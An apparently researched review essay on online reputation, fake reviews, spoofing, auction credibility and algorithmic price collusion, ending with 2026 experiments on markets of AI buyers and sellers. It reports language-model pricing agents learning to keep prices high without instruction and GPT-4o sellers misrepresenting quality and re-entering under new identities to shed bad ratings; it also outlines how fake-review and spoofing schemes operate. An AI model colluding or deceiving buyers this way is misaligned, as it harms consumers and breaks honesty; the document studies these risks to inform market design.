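eBay later promised refunds to buyers whose goods didn't arrive or didn't match the description. Hui, Saeedi and colleagues (2016), in *Reputation and Regulations*, studied how this interacted with the badge that eBay gave its best sellers. The price premium for the badge fell, which makes sense because a buyer with a refund guarantee has less need of a trustworthy seller. But sellers' quality rose and low-quality sellers left at a higher rate. The study estimates that buyer protection raised total welfare, the combined gains of everyone in the market, by 2.9%.

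So a smaller reward for reputation doesn't have to mean less honesty, if another penalty replaces it. But Jin and colleagues (2013), who examined the early years of Eachnet, a Chinese equivalent of eBay, argue that buyer protection can reduce trust, because protected buyers are less careful, which attracts dishonest sellers and encourages them to cheat more. The effect probably depends largely on who pays for the refund. A seller that has to pay loses the sale whenever a buyer catches it lying, but it keeps the money if the platform pays instead.

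### Why almost everyone has a good rating

On early eBay, sellers received negative ratings only 1% of the time. Ratings that cluster near the top are hard to use, and economists call the drift towards such ratings rating inflation. But high scores alone don't prove ratings are too generous. As Digitopoly's *Fixing the Reputation Score at ebay* (2014) points out, a perfect system would also show nearly perfect scores, because nobody would buy from sellers with lower ones.

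Disputes are better evidence of bad sales than ratings are. Digitopoly reports figures from *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* (Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) on 44 million American eBay transactions in October 2011. Buyers left negative feedback on 0.39% of them but opened a formal dispute on 1%. Even if every negative rating came from a disputed sale, about six in ten disputed sales received no negative rating. Buyers who never returned to eBay were especially unlikely to leave feedback, so the public record missed many of the people with the worst experiences.

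Nosko and Tadelis proposed dividing a seller's positive ratings by all of its transactions, instead of by all of its ratings, so that buyers who leave no rating lower the seller's score. A seller with 60 positive ratings from 100 sales then scores worse than one with 80 from 100, even if both have a perfect public score. In a field experiment, eBay ranked sellers who did well on this measure higher in some buyers' search results, and those buyers became more likely to return.

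Some eBay buyers didn't complain about sellers because they feared retaliation. Until 2008, a seller could respond to a complaint by rating the buyer negatively, which hurt buyers who also sold on the site. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels tested two solutions, hiding both ratings until each side had submitted one and letting buyers give extra ratings that sellers couldn't answer. In May 2008 eBay went further and barred sellers from rating buyers negatively. *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study* (Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan, 2018) found that overall quality in the marketplace then improved.

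Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) also found better outcomes once eBay's ratings became more accurate, but they did not find more sellers leaving. They conclude that existing sellers mostly started behaving better. This suggests that many poorly rated sellers could do a decent job once complaints started to appear.

### The market in fake reviews

Sellers can try to improve a weak reputation by buying fake reviews. *Fake It Till You Make It* (Luca and Zervas, 2016) studied restaurant reviews on Yelp, using the roughly 16% that Yelp's software filtered out as a stand-in for fakes. Restaurants were more likely to have suspicious positive reviews when they had few reviews or had recently received bad ones. Chains, which depend less on Yelp, had fewer of these. Restaurants that faced more competition were more likely to receive suspicious negative reviews, presumably from rivals.

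The reviews a filter flags are only a proxy for fake reviews, because filters flag some honest reviews and miss good fakes. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, instead observed sellers buying reviews. Amazon sellers recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups, which averaged about 16,000 members and 568 requests a day. A recruit bought the product with an established American account and posted a five-star review, often with photographs, and the seller refunded the price through PayPal. For about 15% of the products, sellers also paid a commission, averaging $6.24. Because the recruit had bought the product, Amazon marked the review as a verified purchase.

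He and colleagues followed about 1,500 of these products. Nearly all came from independent sellers without a well-known brand, but their average rating was already 4.4 stars when the researchers first saw sellers recruiting reviewers for them, and only 94 were in their first month on Amazon. Once recruiting began, the average of newly posted ratings rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars, new reviews per week nearly doubled, and weekly sales rose from about 16 units to 20. The researchers used a temporary change in Amazon's policy to confirm that manipulated ratings caused a large increase in sales.

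The gain was short-lived, as new ratings and reviews began to fall within a week or two after recruiting ended. The share of one-star reviews rose by about 70%. Among products less than 60 days old, more than a fifth of new ratings two months later were one star. This is evidence against the more charitable theory that sellers buy reviews to get good new products noticed, and that those products then earn real ones.

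Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews of these products, compared with 23% for competing products. But half of the deletions took more than 53 days, while half of the campaigns lasted six days or less. The products also kept most of their gains in search ranking for at least two months. A seller could therefore make money from fake reviews that Amazon later caught.

### Reviews written by machines

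Language models can write reviews that people can't tell from real ones. Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, took 25 real Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products and had an OpenAI model write 25 more, with instructions to vary the length and include typing errors. The 300 British participants told real from fake with 50.8% accuracy, about the same as guessing. Language models did no better. They tended to accept most reviews as real, whereas people were too suspicious of praise and easily believed fake complaints.

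Meng and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a detector trained for the job did well, and others in which detectors failed when the model that wrote the text was unknown. Their own tests used models from early 2025 or before. Newer models may detect fake reviews better, but they also write better, and a forger can keep rewriting a review until the detector passes it.

This makes it difficult to say how common machine-written reviews are. The British government estimated in 2023 that at least one in ten reviews on third-party shopping platforms was fake, but that estimate covers reviews written by people as well as machines. *Risks & Benefits of LLMs & GenAI for Platform Integrity, Healthcare Diagnostics* (2025) cites a 3,333% increase in AI-generated Google reviews from 2019 to 2025, with the final year a projection. The figure comes from Originality.ai, a company that sells AI detection.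 It amounts to a 34-fold rise from an unstated base. The 2025 share would be under 2% if detectors flagged 0.05% of reviews in 2019, but about 17% if they flagged 0.5%. The count would also include reviews by honest customers who asked a chatbot to edit their writing.

The best field evidence doesn't rely on detectors. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026) analyses 13.8 million reviews posted in 2023 and 2024 on Trustpilot, a site where customers rate businesses. It compares reviews from the week before and the week after each of ten dates on which OpenAI cut prices or released a model. Trustpilot marks reviews as verified when it can link them to a real transaction, and about 60% of the reviews were verified. If people were using cheap AI text to write fake reviews, the unverified reviews should have changed more than the verified ones.

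The average unverified rating fell slightly, by 0.017 stars relative to verified ones. The share of one-star reviews rose by about a third of a percentage point, and the share of five-star reviews fell by almost half a percentage point. New models drove the effect, while price cuts contributed little. The effect was strongest for the firms with the fewest and the most reviews. Lerman and colleagues suggest that businesses were using AI to attack competitors. Fake complaints easily fooled people in Meng and colleagues' experiment, so attacking competitors might even be the better tactic.

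There are other explanations. Trustpilot removes about 6% of reviews as fake, most of them automatically, and its filters may catch fake praise more easily than fake attacks. Genuinely angry customers may also have used the new models to write complaints they would otherwise have abandoned. Neither the length of reviews nor their similarity to each other changed significantly, so the case for AI involvement rests mainly on timing. Lerman and colleagues can't estimate the total share of AI reviews, because their design detects only the changes around each date.

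Meng and colleagues conclude that review systems need trustworthy proof of purchase. The fake reviews in the Facebook groups had proof of purchase, though, and most of their cost was the product itself. Cheaper writing therefore saves money mainly on unverified reviews, where writing is the only expense.

Platforms can also look at evidence other than text. Nautilus' *How Can We Spot Fake Product Reviews* describes a method that searches for unusual clusters of products that share reviewers, since sellers who buy reviews have to draw on a fairly small pool of people. A Sybil attack could get around this by making the pool much larger. eBay changed the criteria for its seller badge, which had relied heavily on customers' reviews. According to the American Marketing Association's *When a Trust Badge Changes What Sellers Do* (2026), eBay thought the old version was unfair because reviews, unlike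 verifiable actions by the seller, could reflect things outside the seller's control. Those actions are also harder than reviews to fake with a language model.

### Paying raters for honest reports

Most rating systems pay nothing for accuracy, and often nobody can check a rating against the truth. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) proposed peer prediction, a way to pay for honesty without that check. A platform uses each rater's report to forecast what another rater will say, and pays the first rater more when the forecast is accurate.

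Suppose a laptop refurbisher is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful firm sends a good laptop to 90% of its buyers, and a careless one to 30%, so 60% of buyers overall get a good one. A buyer who gets a good laptop has reason to think the firm is careful, and should put the next buyer's chance of getting a good one at 75%. A buyer who gets a bad laptop should put that chance at 37.5%.

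The platform knows these numbers, so when a buyer reports "good", the platform forecasts a 75% chance that the next rater will also report "good". When the buyer reports "bad", it forecasts a 37.5% chance that the next rater will report "good". Once the next rater reports, the platform pays the buyer $1 minus the square of the difference between the forecast and that report, counting "good" as 1 and "bad" as 0.

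| Buyer's report | Payment if next rater reports "good" | Payment if next rater reports "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "Good" | $0.94 | $0.44 |
| "Bad" | $0.61 | $0.86 |

If other raters are honest, a buyer with a bad laptop can expect to earn about 77 cents for reporting it truthfully and 63 cents for calling it good. A buyer with a good laptop can expect 81 cents for telling the truth and 67 cents for lying. Honest reporting pays more in both cases, and the platform never inspects a laptop.

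The incentives are small, however. Someone who reports "good" without looking expects 74 cents, about 6 cents less than an honest rater earns on average. If testing the battery takes 20 cents' worth of effort, the platform has to pay about four times as much to make testing worthwhile. The payments would have to be more than 140 times larger to outweigh a seller's offer of $20 for five stars.

Agents might make the scheme more practical. Few people would work out these probabilities, or fill in a form for 6 cents. An agent can do both, and could also read a battery log and report on every delivery at very little cost. Resnick and colleagues noted in 2006 that the internet could support such small payments but that nobody was yet using them to reward careful ratings.

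The scheme can fail because it rewards agreement, and raters can agree without being honest. If everyone always reports "good", each earns 94 cents, while honest reports earn an average of 79 cents. Human strangers would need some way to coordinate on this, but copies of one language model may not, because each can predict that the others will reason as it does.

Later designs make this harder. The mechanism in Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) pays raters for agreeing about the same item but subtracts a penalty based on how often they would agree about unrelated items. Raters who call everything good then earn nothing. But if the agents all rate the laptop from its listing, without testing it, they still get paid, because they agree much more about one laptop than about two different ones. A seller with a well-written listing then gets good ratings for bad machines. Copies of the same model that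 honestly misread a battery log in the same way also get paid for agreeing. A platform could pair raters that run different models, or pay for occasional physical inspections and score raters against the results.

### Human limits and shared incentives

Buyers probably ignored complaints about Swanson's new identities because reading them took an extra click. This finding is the least likely to hold for agents, provided someone has told them to check recent complaints and how many buyers left no feedback. Agents could also remove much of the delay in ratings by reporting faults on the day a parcel arrives.

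Resnick and Zeckhauser found that about half of eBay's buyers rated their sellers, apparently out of courtesy. Economic theory predicts that hardly anyone would, because rating takes effort and mostly helps strangers. An agent has no habit of courtesy unless its developer gives it one. If agents post a rating after every purchase by default, the record would be more complete than eBay's was, but it could be less complete if developers treat ratings as a waste of computing power.

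Until 2008, eBay sellers could give buyers negative ratings, so it was sensible for a buyer to keep quiet about a bad seller who might retaliate. An agent acting for that buyer would have the same reason to keep quiet. If shops can see which agents complain and refuse to serve them, retaliation will return, and it will take a rule like eBay's 2008 ban on negative ratings of buyers to stop it.

Sellers cheat before leaving a market and buy reviews because both are profitable, so there's little reason to expect either to disappear when software does the selling, though the profits might change. Buyers' agents that discount sudden bursts of praise would make fake reviews less profitable. Agents that sort by average rating could make them more profitable, because they would respond to a jump from 4.3 to 4.5 stars more reliably than people do. On a site that requires a purchase before a review,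 the seller would still need accounts that the platform trusts, and these stay scarce only if the platform stops software from opening them in bulk.

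## The record of automated trading and pricing

For over a decade, programs have dealt mainly with other programs on financial exchanges, in online advertising auctions and in some kinds of retail pricing. Most are much simpler than language-model agents, and few use words. Their owners have still found several ways to profit at each other's expense, only some of which involve deception.

### Orders that nobody means to fill

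A financial exchange keeps an order book, which lists every outstanding offer to buy or sell with its price and quantity. Trading programs read the book to predict prices. If offers to sell far outweigh offers to buy, for example, the price will probably fall. Spoofing means placing orders to mislead these programs, then cancelling the orders before they are filled.

Suppose the best offer to buy a futures contract is $100.00, the best offer to sell is $100.25, and a spoofer wants to buy cheaply.

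1. The spoofer places a small, genuine order to buy at $99.50.
2. It adds several huge orders to sell at $101.00 and above, where nobody is likely to accept them.
3. Other programs detect the apparent rush to sell and lower their own prices.
4. The price falls to $99.50 and somebody sells to the spoofer.
5. The spoofer cancels the huge orders. Once the price recovers, it can sell at a profit, perhaps helped by some fake orders to buy.

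Each fake order is a binding offer while it stands, so the spoofer lies only about their intentions. Spoofing is riskier than making a non-binding claim because someone might accept the offer. Spoofers limit this risk by placing orders away from the current price, and *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier research that found spoof orders deep in the order book.

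Navinder Sarao, a British trader, automated the process. *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), a release from the CFTC, the American futures regulator, describes a program that placed four to six exceptionally large sell orders, starting at least three or four price points from the best offer, and moved them whenever the market moved. The program ran for more than four hours on 6 May 2010, the day of the "Flash Crash", when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. It modified its orders over 81,000 times that day. These orders made up 20–29% of the sell side of the order book, but only 81 contracts traded. Sarao admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance in the order book that day, which was one of several causes of the crash.

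### Catching spoofers

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 banned spoofing in American futures markets, defining it as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution. Exchanges already had the evidence to enforce the ban, because they log every order, change and cancellation against an account. Surveillance software can search the log for accounts that repeatedly cancel large orders on one side of the order book just after filling small ones on the other. In 2012 the US Securities and Exchange Commission ordered stock exchanges and brokers to build a shared audit trail, so that investigators could follow orders from one exchange to another.

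Even with these records, enforcement was slow. On the day of the crash, the exchange reminded Sarao that traders must enter orders in good faith, according to Treasury & Risk's *Trading Abuses Go Unpunished* (2015). He carried on until April 2015. At JPMorgan, traders placed hundreds of thousands of spoof orders in metals and Treasury futures between 2008 and 2016. The CFTC (2020) found that the bank failed to stop them despite alerts from its surveillance, inquiries from the exchange and the regulator, and allegations from one of its own traders.

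JPMorgan paid $920 million, including $172 million for the gains it had made from spoofing. If that figure was accurate, spoofing was profitable in expectation as long as the chance of punishment was below about 19%. For Sarao, who gave up $12.9 million and paid a $25.7 million penalty, the threshold was a third. This calculation leaves out his guilty plea to two crimes and his permanent trading ban. JPMorgan's 15 traders cost other market participants more than $300 million (Schoenberg and Robinson, 2020, *JP Morgan will pay record settlement to resolve ‘spoofing’ case*), nearly twice what the bank gained.

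Honest traders also cancel most of their orders as prices change, so the ban has to depend on intent. Intent is hard to apply to a program that learns by trial and error, because the program might learn that large cancelled orders tend to precede profits and start spoofing without anybody intending it to. *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) aims to train trading programs to avoid spoofing.

### Why traders keep reading the order book

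A trader that ignores the order book can't be fooled by fake orders, but it also misses the information in honest ones. Xintong Wang and Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan simulated this trade-off with some traders that ignored the book and others that used a method called heuristic belief learning. *Get Real* (2019) explains that this method uses recent orders to estimate the chance that an offer at a given price will succeed.

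In markets without spoofing, traders who learned from the order book generally did better, and their trading brought prices closer to the asset's underlying value. But their presence also meant that a spoofer could move prices. When Wang and Wellman let the traders choose their strategies again with a spoofer present, fewer learned from the book. In most settings some still did, because the honest orders remained useful, and so the market remained open to spoofing.

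*Learning Not to Spoof* found a similar pattern in a simulated market where 1,000 traders ignored the order book and ten watched it closely. Spoofing harmed the ten who watched it. Smaller fake orders provoked less of a response and earned the spoofer less.

Shopping agents face the same choice with reviews. An agent that ignores them is safe from fake ones but loses the information in honest ones. As long as enough reviews are honest, it will probably do better by reading them and accepting that some will fool it, so fake reviews can remain profitable even when buyers know they exist.

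### The race to be first

Most exchanges process orders one at a time as they arrive. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, argue that this is a design flaw. The prices of futures on a share index and of a fund that tracks the same index move together from minute to minute, but over a few milliseconds the correlation breaks down because one updates before the other.

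Suppose the futures price jumps and the fund is now worth $100.10, but a dealer is still offering it at $100.00. The dealer rushes to cancel the offer while ten rivals rush to buy. All eleven have seen the same public news, and the exchange processes whichever message arrives first. If they are equally fast, the dealer is too late ten times out of eleven. The dealer recovers the loss by charging ordinary investors slightly more, and every firm keeps paying for faster connections to keep up.

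Budish and colleagues propose frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for, say, a tenth of a second and fills them all at one price. The dealer's cancellation usually arrives before the orders are filled. If it doesn't, the rivals have to outbid each other, which pushes the price towards $100.10 and removes most of the profit. A firm that is a tenth of a millisecond faster than the dealer benefits only if the news arrives in the last thousandth of the interval. In a letter to the CFTC, Budish, Cramton and Shim added that batching would probably make small flash crashes less likely, because markets would have more orders to absorb a shock.

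This race penalises traders who make firm public offers, even though nobody in it makes a false statement. Online shops could face the same problem if buyers' agents find a pricing mistake and place thousands of orders before anyone corrects it. Shops might respond by making every listed price provisional, so that a listing no longer commits them to sell at that price. Speed could matter to sellers too, since some AI buyers favour whichever offer reaches them first.

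### When the auctioneer lies

Websites sell much of their advertising space in automated auctions that run while a page loads. For years the standard format was the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If the auctioneer follows the rules, an advertiser can do no better than bid what the space is worth to it.

But the auctioneer may not follow the rules. Suppose the top two bids are $10 and $6. The auctioneer can invent a $9 bid and charge the winner $9 instead of $6. The winner sees only its own bid and the price, so it can't tell that the $9 bid was fake. *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* (2023) uses a similar example of a "safe" deviation that no single buyer could detect.

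Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li call an auction credible if its operator can't profit from undetectable cheating. *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026) summarises their proof that no one-shot sealed auction can be credible, maximise revenue and make honest bidding the best strategy all at once. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so the operator can't raise the price by inventing a rival, but bidders have to bid less than the item is worth to them.

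An ascending auction, where the price rises until one bidder remains, keeps both the auctioneer and the bidders honest, although it takes many rounds. Suppose each bidder's value is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $10, the minimum price is $5, and the second-to-last bidder drops out at $6. The auctioneer can sell for $6 now, or pretend that someone is still bidding and push the price to $7. The remaining bidder's value is between $6 and $10, so it has a one in four chance of dropping out before $7, leaving the auctioneer with no sale. Pretending earns $5.25 on average, less than the $6 from selling now. In the sealed version, the auctioneer could lie without this risk because it had already seen the $10 bid.

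Agents make ascending auctions more practical because they can easily bid a hundred times for one item. Alternatively, bidders can use cryptography to lock in hidden bids and reveal them afterwards, so the auctioneer has to commit to any fake bids before it sees the real ones. Neither method necessarily stops private deals. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (2025) considers an auctioneer that secretly offers one bidder different terms that benefit them both.

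Google's advertising exchange, AdX, shows how hard it is to check an operator's conduct. A Texas-led group of states alleged that Google secretly set minimum prices for individual advertisers based on their past bids, which would have much the same effect as the invented $9 bid. Google has disputed the claims. The exchange switched to first-price auctions in 2019.

In a separate federal case, Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in April 2025 that Google had illegally monopolised two markets and tied AdX to its software for publishers. The European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion for favouring AdX, according to Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing*. These decisions concern abuse of market power and don't establish that Google invented bids.

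PPC Land's *Judge spares Google's ad exchange and rewrites its auction rules instead* (2026) reports that Judge Brinkema declined in September 2026 to make Google sell AdX and imposed rules of conduct instead. PPC Land's *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (2026) adds that she rejected a proposal to publish the code for the final stage of the auction. Google had offered to share live bids with rival ad servers and to give up "last look", the advantage of seeing competing bids before making its own. Google says it stopped using that advantage years ago, according to AdExchanger's *Google won't have to break up its ad tech business*. Advertisers can't check the code themselves, so they still have to rely on Google and the court. A shopper is in a similar position when the marketplace that ranks the sellers also supplies the shopper's agent.

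### Programs that learn to keep prices high

Sellers can also hurt buyers without deceiving anyone. The best-known demonstration is *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). Two simulated firms repeatedly chose among 15 prices using Q-learning, which keeps a table of how profitable each action has been in each situation. Each situation was one of the 225 possible pairs of prices from the previous round. The programs often tried random prices at first, and over time they settled on whatever had worked best.

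Calvano and colleagues found that competing pricing programs learned, without communicating, to charge well above the competitive price. Schildknecht (2026), in *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion*, rewrote their code in another language and confirmed the result, with firms capturing 70–90% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits. When Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price, the other cut too, and both then gradually returned to the high price. The researchers interpreted this response as punishment, the same mechanism that sustains cartels in economic theory.

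Replication has supported the finding of high prices better than the claim that programs sustain them by punishing price cuts. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market, then switched off learning to test what each would do. Prices settled about two-thirds of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, and a forced one-round price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. But forcing a program to raise its price set off the same "punishment" as a cut. When matched with a new opponent that would cooperate only until it was undercut, 77% of the programs undercut it within four rounds.

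A program that planned the best possible response to its partner could have earned 17.5% more on average. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices stayed high because the programs had stopped experimenting and never discovered profitable ways to undercut their partners. When the researchers paired programs from different training runs, prices fell to 13% of the way to the monopoly level. Changing partners may not lower prices permanently, though, because Calvano and colleagues found that programs that keep learning partly restore their coordination over tens of thousands of rounds.

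Learning programs don't always reach high prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested seven standard learning methods in a market where the cheapest seller wins every customer. One method often kept prices high. Without it, 20 of the 21 possible pairings ended near the competitive price, though some needed millions of rounds, which is far too slow for most shops. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) studies algorithms that learn faster by using the fact that similar prices tend to have similar results.

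### Evidence from petrol stations

The best evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, couldn't observe which stations had bought it, so they looked for sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster reactions to rivals. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, explain that a station counted as an adopter if at least two of four such markers changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test.

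Stations that were already doing well might be more likely to buy the software, so the researchers used each brand's overall adoption rate to predict whether a station would adopt. They estimate that adoption raised margins by about 15%, but not for stations without a local competitor. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, in which case they rose by almost 40%. An earlier draft, by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), used different criteria for adoption and had smaller estimates (9% overall and 28% when both stations in a pair adopted). The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size. In that draft, margins took about a year to start rising, which suggests that the programs gradually learned to avoid competing, since a simple programming flaw would probably have raised margins immediately.

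Simple pricing rules can go wrong even when the bots using them don't learn. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes how two bots on Amazon drove the price of a biology textbook to about $24 million in 2011, though nobody had to buy it at that price. One bot priced its copy just below the other's, while the other charged about 27% more than the first, so the two prices kept rising.

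People may also interfere with a profitable arrangement. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants could choose to let an algorithm set their prices. Prices started higher when participants could delegate, but fell as they overrode the algorithm and undercut their rivals. Buyers would lose this accidental protection if firms handed over pricing and rarely checked it.

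### Language models as price setters

Language models can reach high prices much faster than Q-learning. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of models set prices for 300 rounds in a market like Calvano's. They told the models to seek long-run profit and didn't mention cooperating or punishing rivals. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level. When the models were told that cutting prices could increase sales, prices were lower but still above that level. The result also held for GPT-5.2, a much stronger model than those in the original experiments.

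Fish and colleagues tested whether reasoning about price wars leads a model to raise prices. When they inserted text about avoiding price wars into the model's written reasoning, it set substantially higher prices. A firm can trigger the same reasoning with an ordinary instruction to focus on long-term profit.

Real competitors will often use different models and have different data. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the sellers to test how much this matters.

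| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 22% |
| One patient, one focused on immediate profit | 10% |
| One with more data on its rival's prices than the other | 7% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient sellers | 36% |
| Four patient sellers | 11% |
| Five patient sellers | 3% |

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) found that mixing models didn't reliably lower prices, whereas the results above suggest that a market with many different sellers is fairly safe. When all four sellers in a market ran the same inexpensive model, Claude captured 79% of the possible gain from collusion, Gemini 72% and DeepSeek 24%. GPT captured none, because its prices drifted above even the monopoly level and drove customers away. Gemini tended to raise the price of any market it was in, and its rivals profited by charging a few cents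 less. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut only about one time in five, so high prices didn't depend on strict punishment here either.

How a firm connects the model to its prices also matters. In Bichler and colleagues' study, models kept prices high when they set a price every round after reading the full price history. Prices moved towards the competitive level when the models instead updated a range of possible prices every 25 rounds, using a summary of their own results. A regulator that tested only the model could therefore miss high prices that depend on how the firm uses it.

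### Harm without a false statement

In Lee's market the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05, so full collusion would cost buyers 54% more per item. Sellers will honour any price they offer in that range. A buyer's agent could verify every product claim and still overpay, because no cheaper seller exists. Colluding sellers also make about two and a half times the competitive profit, so they have more to lose if buyers catch them lying about quality, and may describe their products honestly while overcharging for them.

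A similar problem can arise in financial markets. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated several Q-learning traders that knew an asset's true value. The traders traded cautiously, which kept the price further from that value and earned them more at other investors' expense. If they had competed fully, their trades would have pushed the price close to the true value.

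They did this in two ways. In calm markets where prices adjusted slowly to information, they held back as long as the price stayed near its expected level, and traded aggressively if it moved too far. In noisier or more efficient markets, they learned badly. When bold trades lost money through bad luck, the programs stopped trying them. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity", and it resembles what Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found in pricing programs. Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion requires agreement or intent. That is a reasonable objection to the term, but other investors still lose money.

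Clark and Ershov explain that most countries' competition laws test for communication between firms, so a firm that adopts pricing software on its own breaks no rule even if prices rise. Agents running simulated shops have sometimes agreed on prices in writing, which would be easier to recognise under the law. Learned coordination can also involve the platform. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes research by Affonso in which platforms and sellers separately learn to exploit the same biases in AI shoppers, without any agreement.

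### Members, logs and identical goods

Every order on a financial exchange comes from a known member or one of its clients, and a regulator can fine or ban whoever placed it. A permanent ban could keep Sarao out of the futures markets because he needed a broker to trade, whereas a dishonest seller on the open internet can return under another name.

Exchanges also trade standard goods. One index futures contract is identical to the next, so nobody can lie about its condition, and spoofers lie about supply and demand instead. The record of exchanges is therefore of little use for understanding false product claims, but it is more relevant to fake interest, such as when an agent fills baskets it will never pay for to make a product look popular or keep stock from a rival. This is easier than spoofing because the agent can abandon a basket without having to buy anything. A small deposit for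 reserving stock would restore some of the risk that spoofers face.

Investigators could count Sarao's 81,000 order changes because one exchange had logged them all. Agents' messages and orders are scattered across shops, platforms and payment companies, and few outsiders can see both sides of a deal. A large marketplace could keep a complete log, but it would also hold evidence about its own conduct, as Google does. JPMorgan's traders spoofed for eight years despite complete logs and a dedicated regulator, so fraud in open agent commerce could easily last longer unless buyers or their agents' providers pool what they find.

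Conditions for collusion in agent commerce may already be close to those in the German petrol market, where stations must publish their prices and software can monitor every competitor. The public listings that let buyers' agents compare shops also let sellers' agents detect a price cut within seconds. Private negotiation would make discounts harder for rivals to detect, and Keppo and colleagues' results suggest that sellers with poorer data on each other compete harder. But private negotiation would also leave buyers with fewer public prices to compare.

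## Experiments on reputation in markets of AI buyers and sellers

In 2026, three research teams had language models buy from and sell to each other in simulated markets to test what AI traders do when a seller can lie about quality. The record of automated trading in index futures and petrol doesn't cover this, because those goods are standard. In all three studies, ratings protected buyers less than they could have, partly because the AI buyers used them poorly.

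### Ten sellers who can lie about quality

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran a market with ten sellers and ten buyers, all copies of GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. In each of ten rounds, sellers chose what quality of item to make and what quality to advertise. The platform fixed the price at $8 for anything advertised as high quality and $3 for anything advertised as low quality. A high-quality item cost $4 to make and was worth $12 to a buyer, while a low-quality one cost $2 and was worth $4.

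| True quality | Advertised quality | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | $4 | $4 |
| Low | Low | $1 | $1 |
| Low | High | $6 | −$4 |
| High | Low | −$1 | $9 |

Buyers learned the true quality after paying and gave each purchase a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Everyone could see a seller's totals, but a seller could clear them by re-entering the market under a new identity. Sellers had instructions to maximise profit and explicit permission to advertise any quality, but no instruction to lie.

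The researchers also asked every seller five multiple-choice questions in each round and kept the answers out of its memory. When asked to imagine that this was the last round and that their reputation was about to disappear, sellers always chose to sell low quality. In 63% of answers, sellers said they would escape a bad reputation by re-entering the market, and in 43% they said they would sell low quality at the start, while buyers knew nothing about them. In just 16% of answers, sellers agreed to act dishonestly during a delay before bad ratings appeared. Only that question had an option containing the word "dishonestly", so the wording may explain some of the difference.

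Sellers re-entered the market about 11 times per run. Their written reasoning mentioned deception more often in the last three rounds, but the number of low-quality goods stayed at roughly 10 to 13 per round from the second round onwards. With ratings as the only protection, about 46 of 357 sales per run (13%) were false.

A seller that cared only about profit would have lied far more. The buyers had plenty of money and bought every item on offer, so no seller lost a sale because of bad ratings. A seller could have spent its $18 budget on nine low-quality items, advertised them all as high quality, and made $54 in a round. The average seller made about $12. GPT-4o may have lied less because its instructions said good ratings might attract buyers, or because its training made it reluctant to lie.

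Buying everything was a reasonable strategy. About 17% of the items advertised as high quality were fakes, and at these prices a buyer gains on average as long as fewer than half are fake. But the buyers could have done better by avoiding the sellers with the worst ratings.

### Adding a deposit that liars lose

Lei and colleagues then let sellers attach a warrant. A seller could stake $8 on a claim that an item was high quality, and a buyer who received a low-quality item could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the $8. False sales fell from 45.8 to 14.0 per run. Sellers' total profit rose from $1,234 to $1,625, and buyers' total gain from $776 to $1,485.

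Each condition had only five runs, but the fall in false sales is about three times its standard error, so it's probably not luck. The size of the effect is much less certain, because Lei and colleagues report two different averages for false listings per run in the market without warrants, 46 and 132, and don't explain the difference.

A seller who makes a false claim with a warrant earns $6 if nobody successfully challenges it and loses $2 if somebody does. If p is the chance of a successful challenge, the seller's expected profit in dollars is 6 − 8p. An honest high-quality sale earns $4, so lying is less profitable than honesty when p is above 1/4. Lei and colleagues derive the same threshold in their appendix. In general, the deposit multiplied by the chance of a successful challenge has to exceed what the seller saves by making the worse item, which is $2 here. If buyers successfully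 challenged only one false claim in ten, the deposit would have to be more than $20.

However, this comparison is per item, and low-quality items are cheaper to make. The $18 budget covers nine low-quality items, or four high-quality items and one low-quality item. Selling all nine with false claims earns 54 − 72p dollars, while selling the mixed batch honestly earns $17. If the seller can sell everything it makes, lying is more profitable until buyers challenge just over half of false claims.

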